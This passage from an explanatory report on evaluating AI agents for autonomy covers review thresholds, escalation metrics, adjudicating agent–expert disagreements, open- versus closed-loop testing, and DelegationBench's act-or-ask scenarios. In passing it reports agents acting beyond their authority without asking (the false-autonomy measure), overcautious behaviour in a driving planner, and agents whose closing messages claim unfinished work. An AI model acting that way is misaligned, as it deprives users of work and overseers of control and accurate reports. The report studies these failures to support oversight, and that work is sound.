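| Low-confidence cases sent to an employee | 20 | 50 |
| Agent's mistakes among those cases | 12 | 15 |
| Unreviewed cases that are right | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Reviewed cases that are right | 18 of 20 | 45 of 50 |
| Right in total | 90 | 90 |

Both systems reach 90%, but agent B needs two and a half times as much review. Agent A's low confidence usually means that it has made a mistake, whereas most of agent B's low-confidence answers were right anyway, so employees spend their time on cases that didn't need them. (This is the discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues measured.)

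### Sixteen systems on a clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on audits of past medical care. Each case gives an agent a patient's record and a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases, used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, and tested the thresholds on the other half. The target was to get 76% of cases right, assuming reviewers get 90% of theirs right.

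| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, on the half used to choose thresholds | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination, on the same half | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Held-out cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

A leaderboard would show the two systems tied, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review than Sonnet 5. The tie may be partly luck. The published breakdown of the held-out cases by verdict implies that GPT-5.4 got about 69% of them right unaided and Sonnet 5 about 75%. The thresholds came from the other half of the cases, where the systems did tie, so this gap did not affect them, but it probably explains some of Sonnet 5's higher reliability.

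The amount of review needed at any one target is also a rough measure, because a system's review threshold can be set only at confidence levels it reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported just five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had better discrimination, but Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by a wide margin. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more robust. At a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 needed review of 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%.

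GLM-5.2 looked ready but did not qualify on the held-out test. It scored 76.2% with only 10.9% of its cases reviewed, but its lower bound of 72.5% was too low. Chatrath and colleagues had already allowed for some optimism by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

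Verdicts, as well as stated confidence, can help decide which cases a person should review. A rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person, and used confidence only for the others, needed slightly less review on average than using confidence alone (48.9% of cases, against 53.0%). Chatrath and colleagues had expected this rule to waste reviewers' time, but they report that it didn't. A refund desk might do just as well by sending all claims above $200 to an employee.

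The 76% target covers reviewed and unreviewed cases together, so careful reviewers can make up for poor answers that nobody checks. After subtracting the reviewers' assumed share from the totals, the error rate among unreviewed answers is about 16% for Sonnet 5 and 22% for GPT-5.4. A company most concerned about unreviewed answers would need a separate limit on errors in those answers.

### Using expert evaluations to decide what to release

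Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set exactly that kind of limit. In their workflow, one model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The writer can revise for up to ten rounds. A release rule specifies the score that an answer must reach and the number of rounds allowed. Three scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and ten round limits make 30 possible rules, and a company chooses among them as follows:

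1. It assigns each pilot task one of the three scores at random and runs the workflow until an answer passes or the rounds run out.
2. An expert marks each passing answer right or wrong, until the budget of evaluations is spent.
3. For each rule, the company calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%, the most it will tolerate. It approves the rule if that probability is low enough, with a strict cut-off because it is testing 30 rules at once.
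4. It adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people keep all the work.

This keeps the chance of adopting a rule that exceeds the 5% limit at or below 10%. A rule that allows all ten rounds can pass with no errors in 88 released answers, or one error in 128.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports and held out 1,000 to measure the results. They compared it with rules that use no expert evaluations and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

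| Rule | Expert evaluations | Answers released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the method | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen by the method | 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | None | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | None | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | None | 1.3% | 0% |

The extra evaluations did not make the answers any better. With 5,000 evaluations, the method chose the same rule in 29 of 30 repetitions, which was to release the first answer that gets a perfect score within ten rounds. That rule releases 25% of answers. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved the rule in only three repetitions and released nothing in the other 27, so the average was 2.5%. A manager who had guessed this rule would have got the same results without the evaluations, but with no evidence that it was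 safe. The comparison doesn't include it among the rules that need no experts, which makes the method's advantage look larger than it is.

The evidence took a lot of expert time to collect. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as writing one, 5,000 evaluations save time overall only after about 20,000 further questions. Many of the evaluations went to rules that were never going to pass, because looser thresholds let through far more answers for the experts to judge. Only about one evaluation in eight concerned answers with a perfect score. The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on how far a rule's error rate is below the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a rule five percentage points under the limit needed 600 evaluations and a rule one point under needed 16,300.

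On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the method approved no rule in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 evaluations. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.5% on the calibration questions, but each repetition included too few of the rule's answers to establish that. When Cho and Sun raised the tolerance to 10%, the method approved the rule in 22 of the 30 repetitions.

The judgements in this study came from the benchmark's answer key, which the researchers corrected with an updated grader, the coding agent Codex and their own checks. A company's experts would sometimes disagree or make mistakes, and the guarantee holds only relative to their judgements.

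### Measuring what the agent escalates

A company also needs to know whether an agent sends the right cases to people. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines measures for this. Armesto and Kolb are executives at a software firm and offer no data, but their definitions are useful on their own. In the example below, a refund desk's policy requires a person's approval for 20 of 200 requests. The agent escalates 30 requests, including 12 of those 20, and decides the other 170 itself.

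| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review burden | Share of cases that a person reviews | 30 of 200, 15% |
| Escalation precision | Share of escalations that needed a person | 12 of 30, 40% |
| Escalation recall | Share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated before acting | 12 of 20, 60% |
| False-autonomy rate | Share of actions beyond the agent's authority that it took without asking | 8 of 20, 40% |
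| Over-escalation rate | Share of cases escalated although the agent had authority to decide them | 18 of 200, 9% |

Here the false-autonomy rate is one minus recall. This would not hold if the agent sometimes neither acted nor asked, for example by leaving a request unanswered. Armesto and Kolb measure the burden in seconds of human time per authorised action, which is better when some reviews take much longer than others. At two minutes per review, this desk would spend 3,600 seconds for 192 authorised decisions, or about 19 seconds per decision.

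Precision and recall are each misleading on their own. The fraud rule had a precision of 100%, but it caught only 2 of the agent's 21 mistakes, a recall of about 10%. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but saves no work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for help when they should, combines the two in a harmonic mean, so that an agent can't score well by asking dozens of questions in case one is relevant. The refund agent would score 0.48. But a harmonic mean gives precision and recall equal weight, and an unauthorised payment is probably much worse for a refund desk than an unnecessary question.

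### Reviewers who are right 90% of the time

No reviewers took part in the clinical-audit study, which is a serious weakness in research meant to test agents together with their reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right. The results changed a great deal when they recalculated them under other assumptions.

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | Review needed by GPT-5.4 | Review needed by Claude Sonnet 5 |
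|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The difference between the two systems almost disappears when reviewers are perfect. When reviewers make mistakes, sending them more cases helps less, so it matters more that the agent picks the right cases to send. If reviewers are assumed to be 90% accurate, no policy in the study can exceed 90% accuracy, and reaching 85% requires reviewing more than nine in ten cases.

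A single accuracy figure for reviewers is unrealistic. They receive the cases that the agent found hard, which people may find hard too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure, so a policy that sends them more cases could lower their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Reviewers may also defer to the agent's answer.

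Under READY, a company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by having its employees handle the escalated cases in the held-out half and counting how many they get right. Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen policy would still qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A company could compare its employees' accuracy with those figures before trusting either policy.

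Even with good reviewers, 76% is a low bar. It permits mistakes in nearly a quarter of cases, and Sonnet 5 came within about a point of it on the held-out cases without any review. That might do for a first pass over old records, but it would be unacceptable for paying refunds. The definition of success was also lenient, requiring only the right verdict. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's process had a defect serious enough to disqualify the work. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the review needed rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and all three Gemini systems could qualify only if people reviewed everything. (Their text describes GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 as undeployable under this definition, but their table shows both qualifying.) They also suggest a separate limit on the most costly failures, since otherwise a wrongful payment of $5,000 counts the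 same as one of $5, but they didn't test such a limit in their study.

Scale AI sells data and evaluation services, so it stands to gain if companies come to expect this kind of qualification. Largely the same team also created the clinical benchmark. The paper includes unflattering results, such as the success of the simpler rule, which is somewhat reassuring. A trial by a company with its own reviewers would be better evidence.

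Both methods also depend on later cases resembling those in the pilot. A retailer that qualified its agent in March on requests about damaged kettles would have no guarantee for requests about unwanted gifts in December. Like Pan and colleagues, Chatrath and colleagues call for a retest after any material change. A company knows when it has changed a model, but a change in its customers' requests is easier to miss, and READY does not yet monitor for such changes.

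## When agent and expert disagree, who is right?

At the refund desk, the agent and the employee disagreed on 28 of 200 requests. Such disagreements come in four kinds, and a company should respond to each differently.

| Kind | Example at the refund desk | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good choices | The claim is a day late, and the policy leaves late claims to the employee's discretion | Count both choices as correct |
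| Agent error | The agent pays for a kettle that the customer bought elsewhere | Fix the agent, or send such claims to a person |
| Human error | The employee overlooks a photo of the damage and refuses a valid claim | Correct the reference |
| Different information | The customer told the employee by phone that he had dropped the kettle | Give the agent the same information, or leave such claims to people |

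Sometimes nobody can settle a disagreement until the company decides what its rule means. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, a single clinician who could see the reasoning behind the reference verdicts re-examined the disputed cases. Most of the disputes came from different views on whether to read the eligibility rules literally or as a rough first screen, and few came from clear mistakes in the reference verdicts. A refund policy that allows "30 days" without specifying whether they run from the order or the delivery would cause the same problem.

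### How adjudication works

A company can sort the other disagreements through adjudication, in which experts who took no part in the original decisions grade both choices. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a careful version. Two doctors first diagnosed each of 111 cases themselves, using the same information as the agent. They then marked the recorded diagnosis and the agent's diagnosis each as valid or not valid, so both could be valid, or neither. When the two doctors differed, a third decided.

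Adjudicators should make their own judgment before seeing a machine's reasoning, because the reasoning can change their minds. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded the importance of facts from medical consultations and disagreed with the machine on 15 of them. After seeing the machine's grades and reasoning, the clinician changed five grades and kept ten. The changes may have been improvements, since the reasoning drew attention to context that the clinician had passed over quickly. But if the clinician had seen the reasoning from the start, nobody would know which grades were independent.

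Adjudicators should also grade some of the cases on which the agent and the person agreed. When the choice is between yes and no, grading only the disagreements can raise the agent's score but never lower it, because the agent gains a point each time the adjudicators overturn the person's decision, while mistakes that both made go undetected.

### The Cedars-Sinai Connect study

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known adjudication of this kind. It covers Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in California. A patient answers about 25 questions in a chat, and an AI system uses the answers and the patient's health record to recommend a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The system combines specialised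 machine-learning models with rules based partly on medical guidelines. It is not a language-model agent, but its recommendations resemble a short plan.

The study examined 461 visits from June and July 2024. The AI and the physician counted as agreeing only if they matched on the type of diagnosis, the prescription (including dose), the type of laboratory tests, non-urgent referrals and urgent referrals. They agreed in 262 visits, or 56.8%.

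Four experienced physicians then adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements. Each sampled agreement counted about three times in the totals to represent the agreements they did not review. At least two physicians scored each case. If their scores were more than one level apart, a third joined them to discuss the case, which happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements.

| Adjudicators' rating | AI recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
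|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's and the physician's plans were equally good in 67.9% of visits, the AI's was better in 20.8%, and the physician's was better in 11.3%. In most of the ties, the two had agreed. If all the agreements were ties, then of the 199 disagreements, the AI's plan was better in about 96, the physician's was better in about 52, and the two were equally good in about 51. A manager who treated every disagreement as an AI error would then have been wrong about three-quarters of the time.

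The adjudicators also gave reasons for the 111 disagreements in which the scores differed and at least one side's choice was inadequate or worse. Where the AI did better, the physician had most often left out a test or treated the patient without one, departed from guidelines, or failed to refer someone who needed to be seen in person. Where the physician did better, the AI had most often sent people to the emergency department unnecessarily. But in nearly three in ten of the cases where the physician did better, the physician had different information from the AI, because the patient's story changed during the visit or the video showed something that the chat could not.

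Several features of the study favoured the AI. The adjudicators could tell from the format which recommendations were the AI's. K Health, which developed the system, funded the study, and its employees helped conduct the adjudication, although university and hospital researchers led the interpretation. The rating scale defined optimal care partly as following guidelines, which were built into the system's rules. Adjudicators read transcripts but did not watch the videos, so a physician who acted on something they saw could have appeared to act without a reason.

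The 77.1% also leaves out the cases that were hardest for the AI. The study covered only types of symptom on which the system had already done well, and of the 639 such visits with complete records, it excluded 133 in which the system had withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low.

The physicians could see the AI's recommendations by scrolling down, but nobody recorded whether they did. A senior author quoted by Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) called this the study's "major uncertainty". Physicians who looked may have agreed with the AI more often, and made better decisions, than they would have on their own. Zeltzer and colleagues therefore consider their estimate of the AI's potential benefit conservative. The study also has no follow-up data on the patients, so it can't show whether the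 better-rated choices led to better health.

### Blinded studies from 2026

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) blinded their raters more carefully in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. For 98 patients, three physicians per case then rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plan against the clinician's. To disguise the source, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a language model put both plans into the same template.

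The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the health record and see AMIE's conversation. Google's parent company funded the study.

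The attempt to disguise the source of each list only partly worked. The researchers report that raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and identified it correctly in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, which is better than chance. Shortening the lists also removed part of AMIE's output, usually its less likely diagnoses, so the raters did not judge all of it.

Even with blinding, someone has to decide what the adjudicators should reward. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), blinded physicians rated AI answers to patients above those of other physicians. The AI's advantage was much smaller for accuracy than for other qualities such as completeness, and some AI answers were less accurate than the physician's. If a refund desk gave points for thoroughness, its adjudicators might likewise prefer the agent's long replies.

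A German study, *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026), separated errors from missing information more clearly. It tested software that reads a retinal scan and recommends an injection or a wait for patients with an eye disease that can destroy central vision. The software agreed with the hospital's specialists on 357 of 429 scans. Three senior specialists regraded the 72 disagreements without knowing either decision, first from the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and then with the full medical record.

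Senior specialists overturned the hospital's decision in 12 of the 72 cases. After a slight adjustment to the software's threshold, 61 disagreements with the specialists remained. In 14 of these, the decision depended on something other than the state of the disease, such as a patient refusing treatment. In another 7, the decision required earlier scans or medical history, and 12 involved poor images. The researchers attributed 27 of the other 28 to signs of disease that the software had missed or misread. The first two groups, about a third of the disagreements, arose because the software lacked information that the specialists had, so better image reading would not have fixed them.

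The senior specialists also regraded 25 cases on which the software and the hospital had agreed, and overturned one. If those 25 were typical, about 14 of the 357 agreements would be wrong, more than the 12 hospital decisions overturned among the disagreements. One case is far too few for a reliable estimate, but a pilot could miss about that many shared mistakes.

The agent came off worse in Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*. It answered 469 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, including whether they were eligible for particular therapies. The reference was the answer that two oncologists had agreed on, or that a senior haematologist had settled. The same haematologist sorted the 115 cases in which the agent's answer differed:

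| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error that matters clinically | 33 | 29% |
| Minor agent error | 24 | 21% |
| Acceptable answer, or ambiguous question | 39 | 34% |
| Error in the experts' reference | 11 | 10% |
| Partly correct, or a technical failure | 8 | 7% |

The haematologist had also written the questions and was not formally blinded, but a blinded second rater sorted the cases in much the same way. The agent's error rate of 12.2% was close to the 13.6% rate at which the oncologists disagreed with each other, but 58% of the agent's errors mattered clinically, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements.

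Who is right therefore seems to depend heavily on who the human is. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the AI was compared with one physician in a video visit that lasted 18 minutes on average, and when they disagreed, the AI did better nearly twice as often as the physician. The eye specialists, who had the full record, were wrong in fewer than a fifth of the disagreements, as were the oncologists' settled answers. This pattern is only suggestive because the systems and tasks were so different. Still, a company that compares its agent with one busy employee should expect more of the disagreements to involve human errors than a company that uses a panel.

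### Why a better agent can agree less

When the agent is better than the person, agreement has a ceiling that falls as the agent improves. Suppose every case has exactly one right answer, and the agent is right 77% of the time and the person 67%, roughly the shares of optimal ratings at Cedars-Sinai Connect. They can both be right in at most 67% of cases, and can both give the same wrong answer in at most 23%. In the remaining 10%, the agent must be right and the person wrong, so they can agree at most 90% of the time. In general,

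maximum agreement = 1 − |a − h|,

where a is the agent's accuracy and h is the person's.

The agent and the person would reach 90% agreement only if the agent made no mistakes that the person didn't also make. If their errors were independent, both would be right in 0.77 × 0.67, or about 52% of cases. On a yes-or-no question they would also agree whenever both were wrong, which adds 0.23 × 0.33, or about 8%. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, both were optimal in 58.3% of visits, somewhat more than the 52% expected from independent errors, perhaps because some cases were easy for both or because physicians had read the AI's advice.

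Four hypothetical agents, compared with the same person on yes-or-no questions, show what this does to a ranking.

| Agent | Accuracy | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision, including the mistakes | 67% | 100% |
| Copies the person but corrects some mistakes | 77% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the person | 77% | 59% |
| Is always right | 100% | 67% |

Ranking the agents by agreement puts the perfect agent third and the worst agent first. This reversal happens only when an agent shares the person's mistakes. If the agents' errors are independent of the person's, and the person is right more than half the time, more accurate agents agree with the person more often, as the last two rows show. Agreement is therefore most misleading when one of the agents has learned from the decisions used as the reference, for example by looking up past cases. It is also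 misleading when the people do badly, as they did in DASH 3.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. In positions from professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting to learn. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero matched 51.3% of the professionals' moves. It won 89 of 100 games against an earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0.

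These match rates are for the network's first choice, before the program searches ahead to select its move. The search makes the program far stronger, so the rates don't show how often the moves it played would have matched. They also don't show how often professionals make mistakes, because some positions have several equally good moves. Gavin overlooks this in a blog post, inferring from the roughly 50% match that even the best players choose suboptimal moves at least half the time.

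### When there is no better standard

Those who favour measuring agreement can reply that Go is a special case, because every game ends with a winner and a program can play millions of them. A cancer treatment may take years to show its effect. It may take months to find out whether a generous refund keeps a customer, and how generous the company should be is partly a question of values. An adjudicator's verdict on such a case is another person's opinion, so adjudication measures agreement with a panel instead of agreement with the employee.

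The strength of this reply depends on the question. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes between checks with a factual answer, such as whether a medical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, and judgements, such as whether the note is complete enough. If people disagree about the instruction, someone has made an error, and adjudicators can resolve it. Clinicians can disagree about completeness for good reasons, and that disagreement is worth recording as it stands. At the refund desk, adjudicators can establish whether the kettle arrived damaged and whether the claim was in time. For discretionary cases, the employees' usual practice may be the best available standard, unless the manager wants to change that practice.

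Even when neither side is clearly right, disagreement shows where experts should spend their time. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used it this way to check a medical test set. A researcher ranked the cases by how far the original answer differed from a newly computed one, and physicians worked out 50 of them without knowing the earlier answers.

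Studying the disagreements can also show which future cases need a person. The eye-scan software gives each scan a score from 0 to 100. Among scans where the decision depended on the disease, 22% had middling scores, and these accounted for 22 of the software's 47 errors. Sending them to a specialist would catch nearly half of the errors and leave the other 78% of scans to the software. Rothaus and colleagues chose the range of scores from the same data, so they would need to confirm it on new patients.

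For the refund desk, adjudicating all 28 disagreements and a random 40 of the 172 agreements would mean reviewing only about a third of the cases. It would also give the manager an estimate of how often the agent and the employee agree but are both wrong.

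## Do choices on paper predict what an agent does when it acts?

Adjudication can show how good the agent's choices were, but in shadow mode those choices never take effect. In an open-loop comparison, such as shadow mode or a test on archived cases, evaluators score the agent's choices at recorded decision points, and those choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the agent acts in a simulator or in the world and has to deal with the consequences.

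An agent with real autonomy works in a closed loop, so a company that grants autonomy because of good open-loop scores is assuming that these scores predict closed-loop performance.

### How small errors compound

An open-loop test of several steps resets the agent to the employee's record before each step, as the next-step measure did in the kettle example. Suppose the agent looks up the wrong order at the second step. The test records one mistake and shows the agent the right order at the third step. Without the reset, the agent would read the policy for the wrong product, tell the customer something untrue and receive a confused reply. The employee's record contains nothing like that conversation, so it can't show how the agent would handle it.

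Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps in familiar situations, but at 30% of steps after its first mistake. Its open-loop score is 95% however long the task is.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistakes | Expected mistakes if reset after each step | Expected mistakes if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 13% | 2.0 | 7.6 |

When the task is four times as long, the agent makes nearly eight times as many mistakes. This result depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is invented. An agent that noticed each mistake at once and got back on track would make no more mistakes acting alone than in the open-loop test, but an open-loop test can't measure the ability to recover.

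### Evidence from self-driving cars

In self-driving research, a planner is the software that decides where the car should go. Researchers can measure how closely its choices match an expert's in recordings, then let the same planner drive in a simulator.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to imitate an automated expert. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The magnitude rose to 0.77 when the researchers also measured errors on images from cameras angled 30 degrees to the left and right. Those images resemble what a car sees after it has gone off course, so they test whether a model would steer back.

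Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with higher open-loop scores can have lower closed-loop scores. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how close a planner's path is to the human driver's, and its closed-loop score measures safe progress. Both run from 0 to 100.

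| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a network trained to predict the human path | 86 | 54 |
| Simple car-following rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |
| The human's own drive, replayed | 100 | 80 |

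In one scenario, PDM-Open began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second of driving and eventually left the road. The car-following rules kept the car on the road, but in a different lane from the human's, which lowered their open-loop score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, warns that the simulated traffic obeys similar rules, which may favour rule-based planners. That doesn't explain the gap, since each planner scored about the same when the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

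PDM-Hybrid shows how easily a planner's open-loop score can rise without its driving improving. In nuPlan, only the first two seconds of a plan affect how the car moves. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and makes the later part more like a human's. Its open-loop score is twice that of PDM-Closed, but the two drive equally well.

The last row is the most relevant to a pilot evaluation. A perfect copy of the human's drive scored 94 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths, but only 80 when they could react. The human's choices suited what the other drivers did in the recording, and a copy can't adapt when they do something else.

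Newer studies mostly confirm that closeness to an expert is a poor guide. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, retested Codevilla and colleagues' two best error measures on 82 model variants, with longer routes and a fuller score for driving. The correlations, originally about 0.65, were 0.22 and 0.56. A new measure that gives more weight to errors made when the model is unsure reached 0.69. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and driving score. (With only seven planners, even a fairly strong correlation could miss significance.)

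The same study found that a different open-loop score predicted closed-loop driving much better. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates a planner's next four seconds and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, instead of on closeness to a human. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop driving was 0.90. But SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight, fell from third place to fifth on whole routes because it was too cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest that such faults build up over time. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2% over four seconds, but on a full route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

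Open-loop scores are more useful for comparing versions of one system. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that open-loop and closed-loop performance improved together as researchers trained one series of models with more computing power. But this depends on the measure. Across 20 saved versions of the planner described in *iPad* (2025), those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests, perhaps because the recorded traffic didn't react to the planner. A company might reasonably use archived cases to compare two versions of its refund agent, but should be more cautious about using them to choose between agents from different vendors.

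### Web agents can do better live than on paper

With web agents, by contrast, tests on recorded tasks often underestimate success. Mind2Web, a widely used set of recorded tasks on real websites, compares an agent's next action with the one a person took. A task counts as a success only if every action matches. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls the resulting score a lower bound on the true success rate, because other routes might also work, and cites an agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks on recordings and 36% on live websites.

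Model rankings can also change. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), GPT-4 was much worse than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained for the task, at predicting recorded steps. On live websites, however, GPT-4 completed 4.4 percentage points more tasks.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Mind2Web and on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites.

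| Model | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks matched in full | WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 6% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 40% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37% | 4% | 33% |

The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of acting. Still, these agents complete a third or more of WebArena's tasks, and anyone who saw only the 4% to 6% would conclude that they were nearly useless on the web.

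Web agents run into problems that a recording would not reveal. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that three agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-up windows.

Live tests can also be wrong. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) compared five models' self-reported scores on live websites with their scores on a fixed copy of the same benchmark, where the agents also act. The scores on the copy were 12.8 to 33.1 points lower. This may be partly because the copy's scoring is stricter. It checks the website's database, so an agent gets no credit for a booking it never submitted. A refund desk should likewise check that the money has moved rather than rely on the agent's closing message.

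Driving and the web probably differ because a web agent can undo a mistake such as opening the wrong page, while a car that has left the road can't go back. A refund agent can make both kinds of mistake. Open-loop scores may underrate its searches through customer records, where several routes lead to the same order, and overrate its handling of payments.

### DelegationBench: judging an action and taking it

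Besides compounding errors, a gap may arise because an agent chooses differently when it acts than when it gives an opinion. Pochampally (2026) tested this in *DelegationBench* for the decision whether to act or check with the user first, which matters in any pilot.

The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail image to the Trash. In the matching scenario, the action deletes the image permanently. There are 48 such pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result. If a model takes a feature into account, its decision should differ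 between the two scenarios in a pair.

Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, then judged each scenario five times.

**A simple keyword rule agreed with the students more often than most of the models did.** After looking at the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a rule that asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if it contains one of 14 risky words outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It matched the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models' rates of acting moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them. The rule is a deliberate counterexample, showing that a policy can score well on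 agreement while ignoring most of what should affect the decision.

The number of pairs that change doesn't reliably measure good judgement either. Qwen 3.6 27B had the highest count, 34, but it was also the least consistent model across repeats, so some of its changes may be noise. Responding to a feature can also lower a model's agreement with the students. When the user had not asked for the action, the models' rates of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but most students still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 scenarios.

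**The format of the question changed the answers.** Pochampally gave the models 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, such as a menu, a policy-style version and an open question. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting moved by at most 4.2 points from its rate in the original format, but GPT-OSS-20B's moved by 52.5 points. A pilot that uses only one format can't show how much of its result comes from that format.

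**Every model asked the user questions less often when it had to act.** The same 48 scenarios became tasks in a sandbox with 15 simulated tools. The models had to choose their own actions instead of being shown a proposed one, and they could ask the user a question at any time.

| Model | Agreement with the students | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
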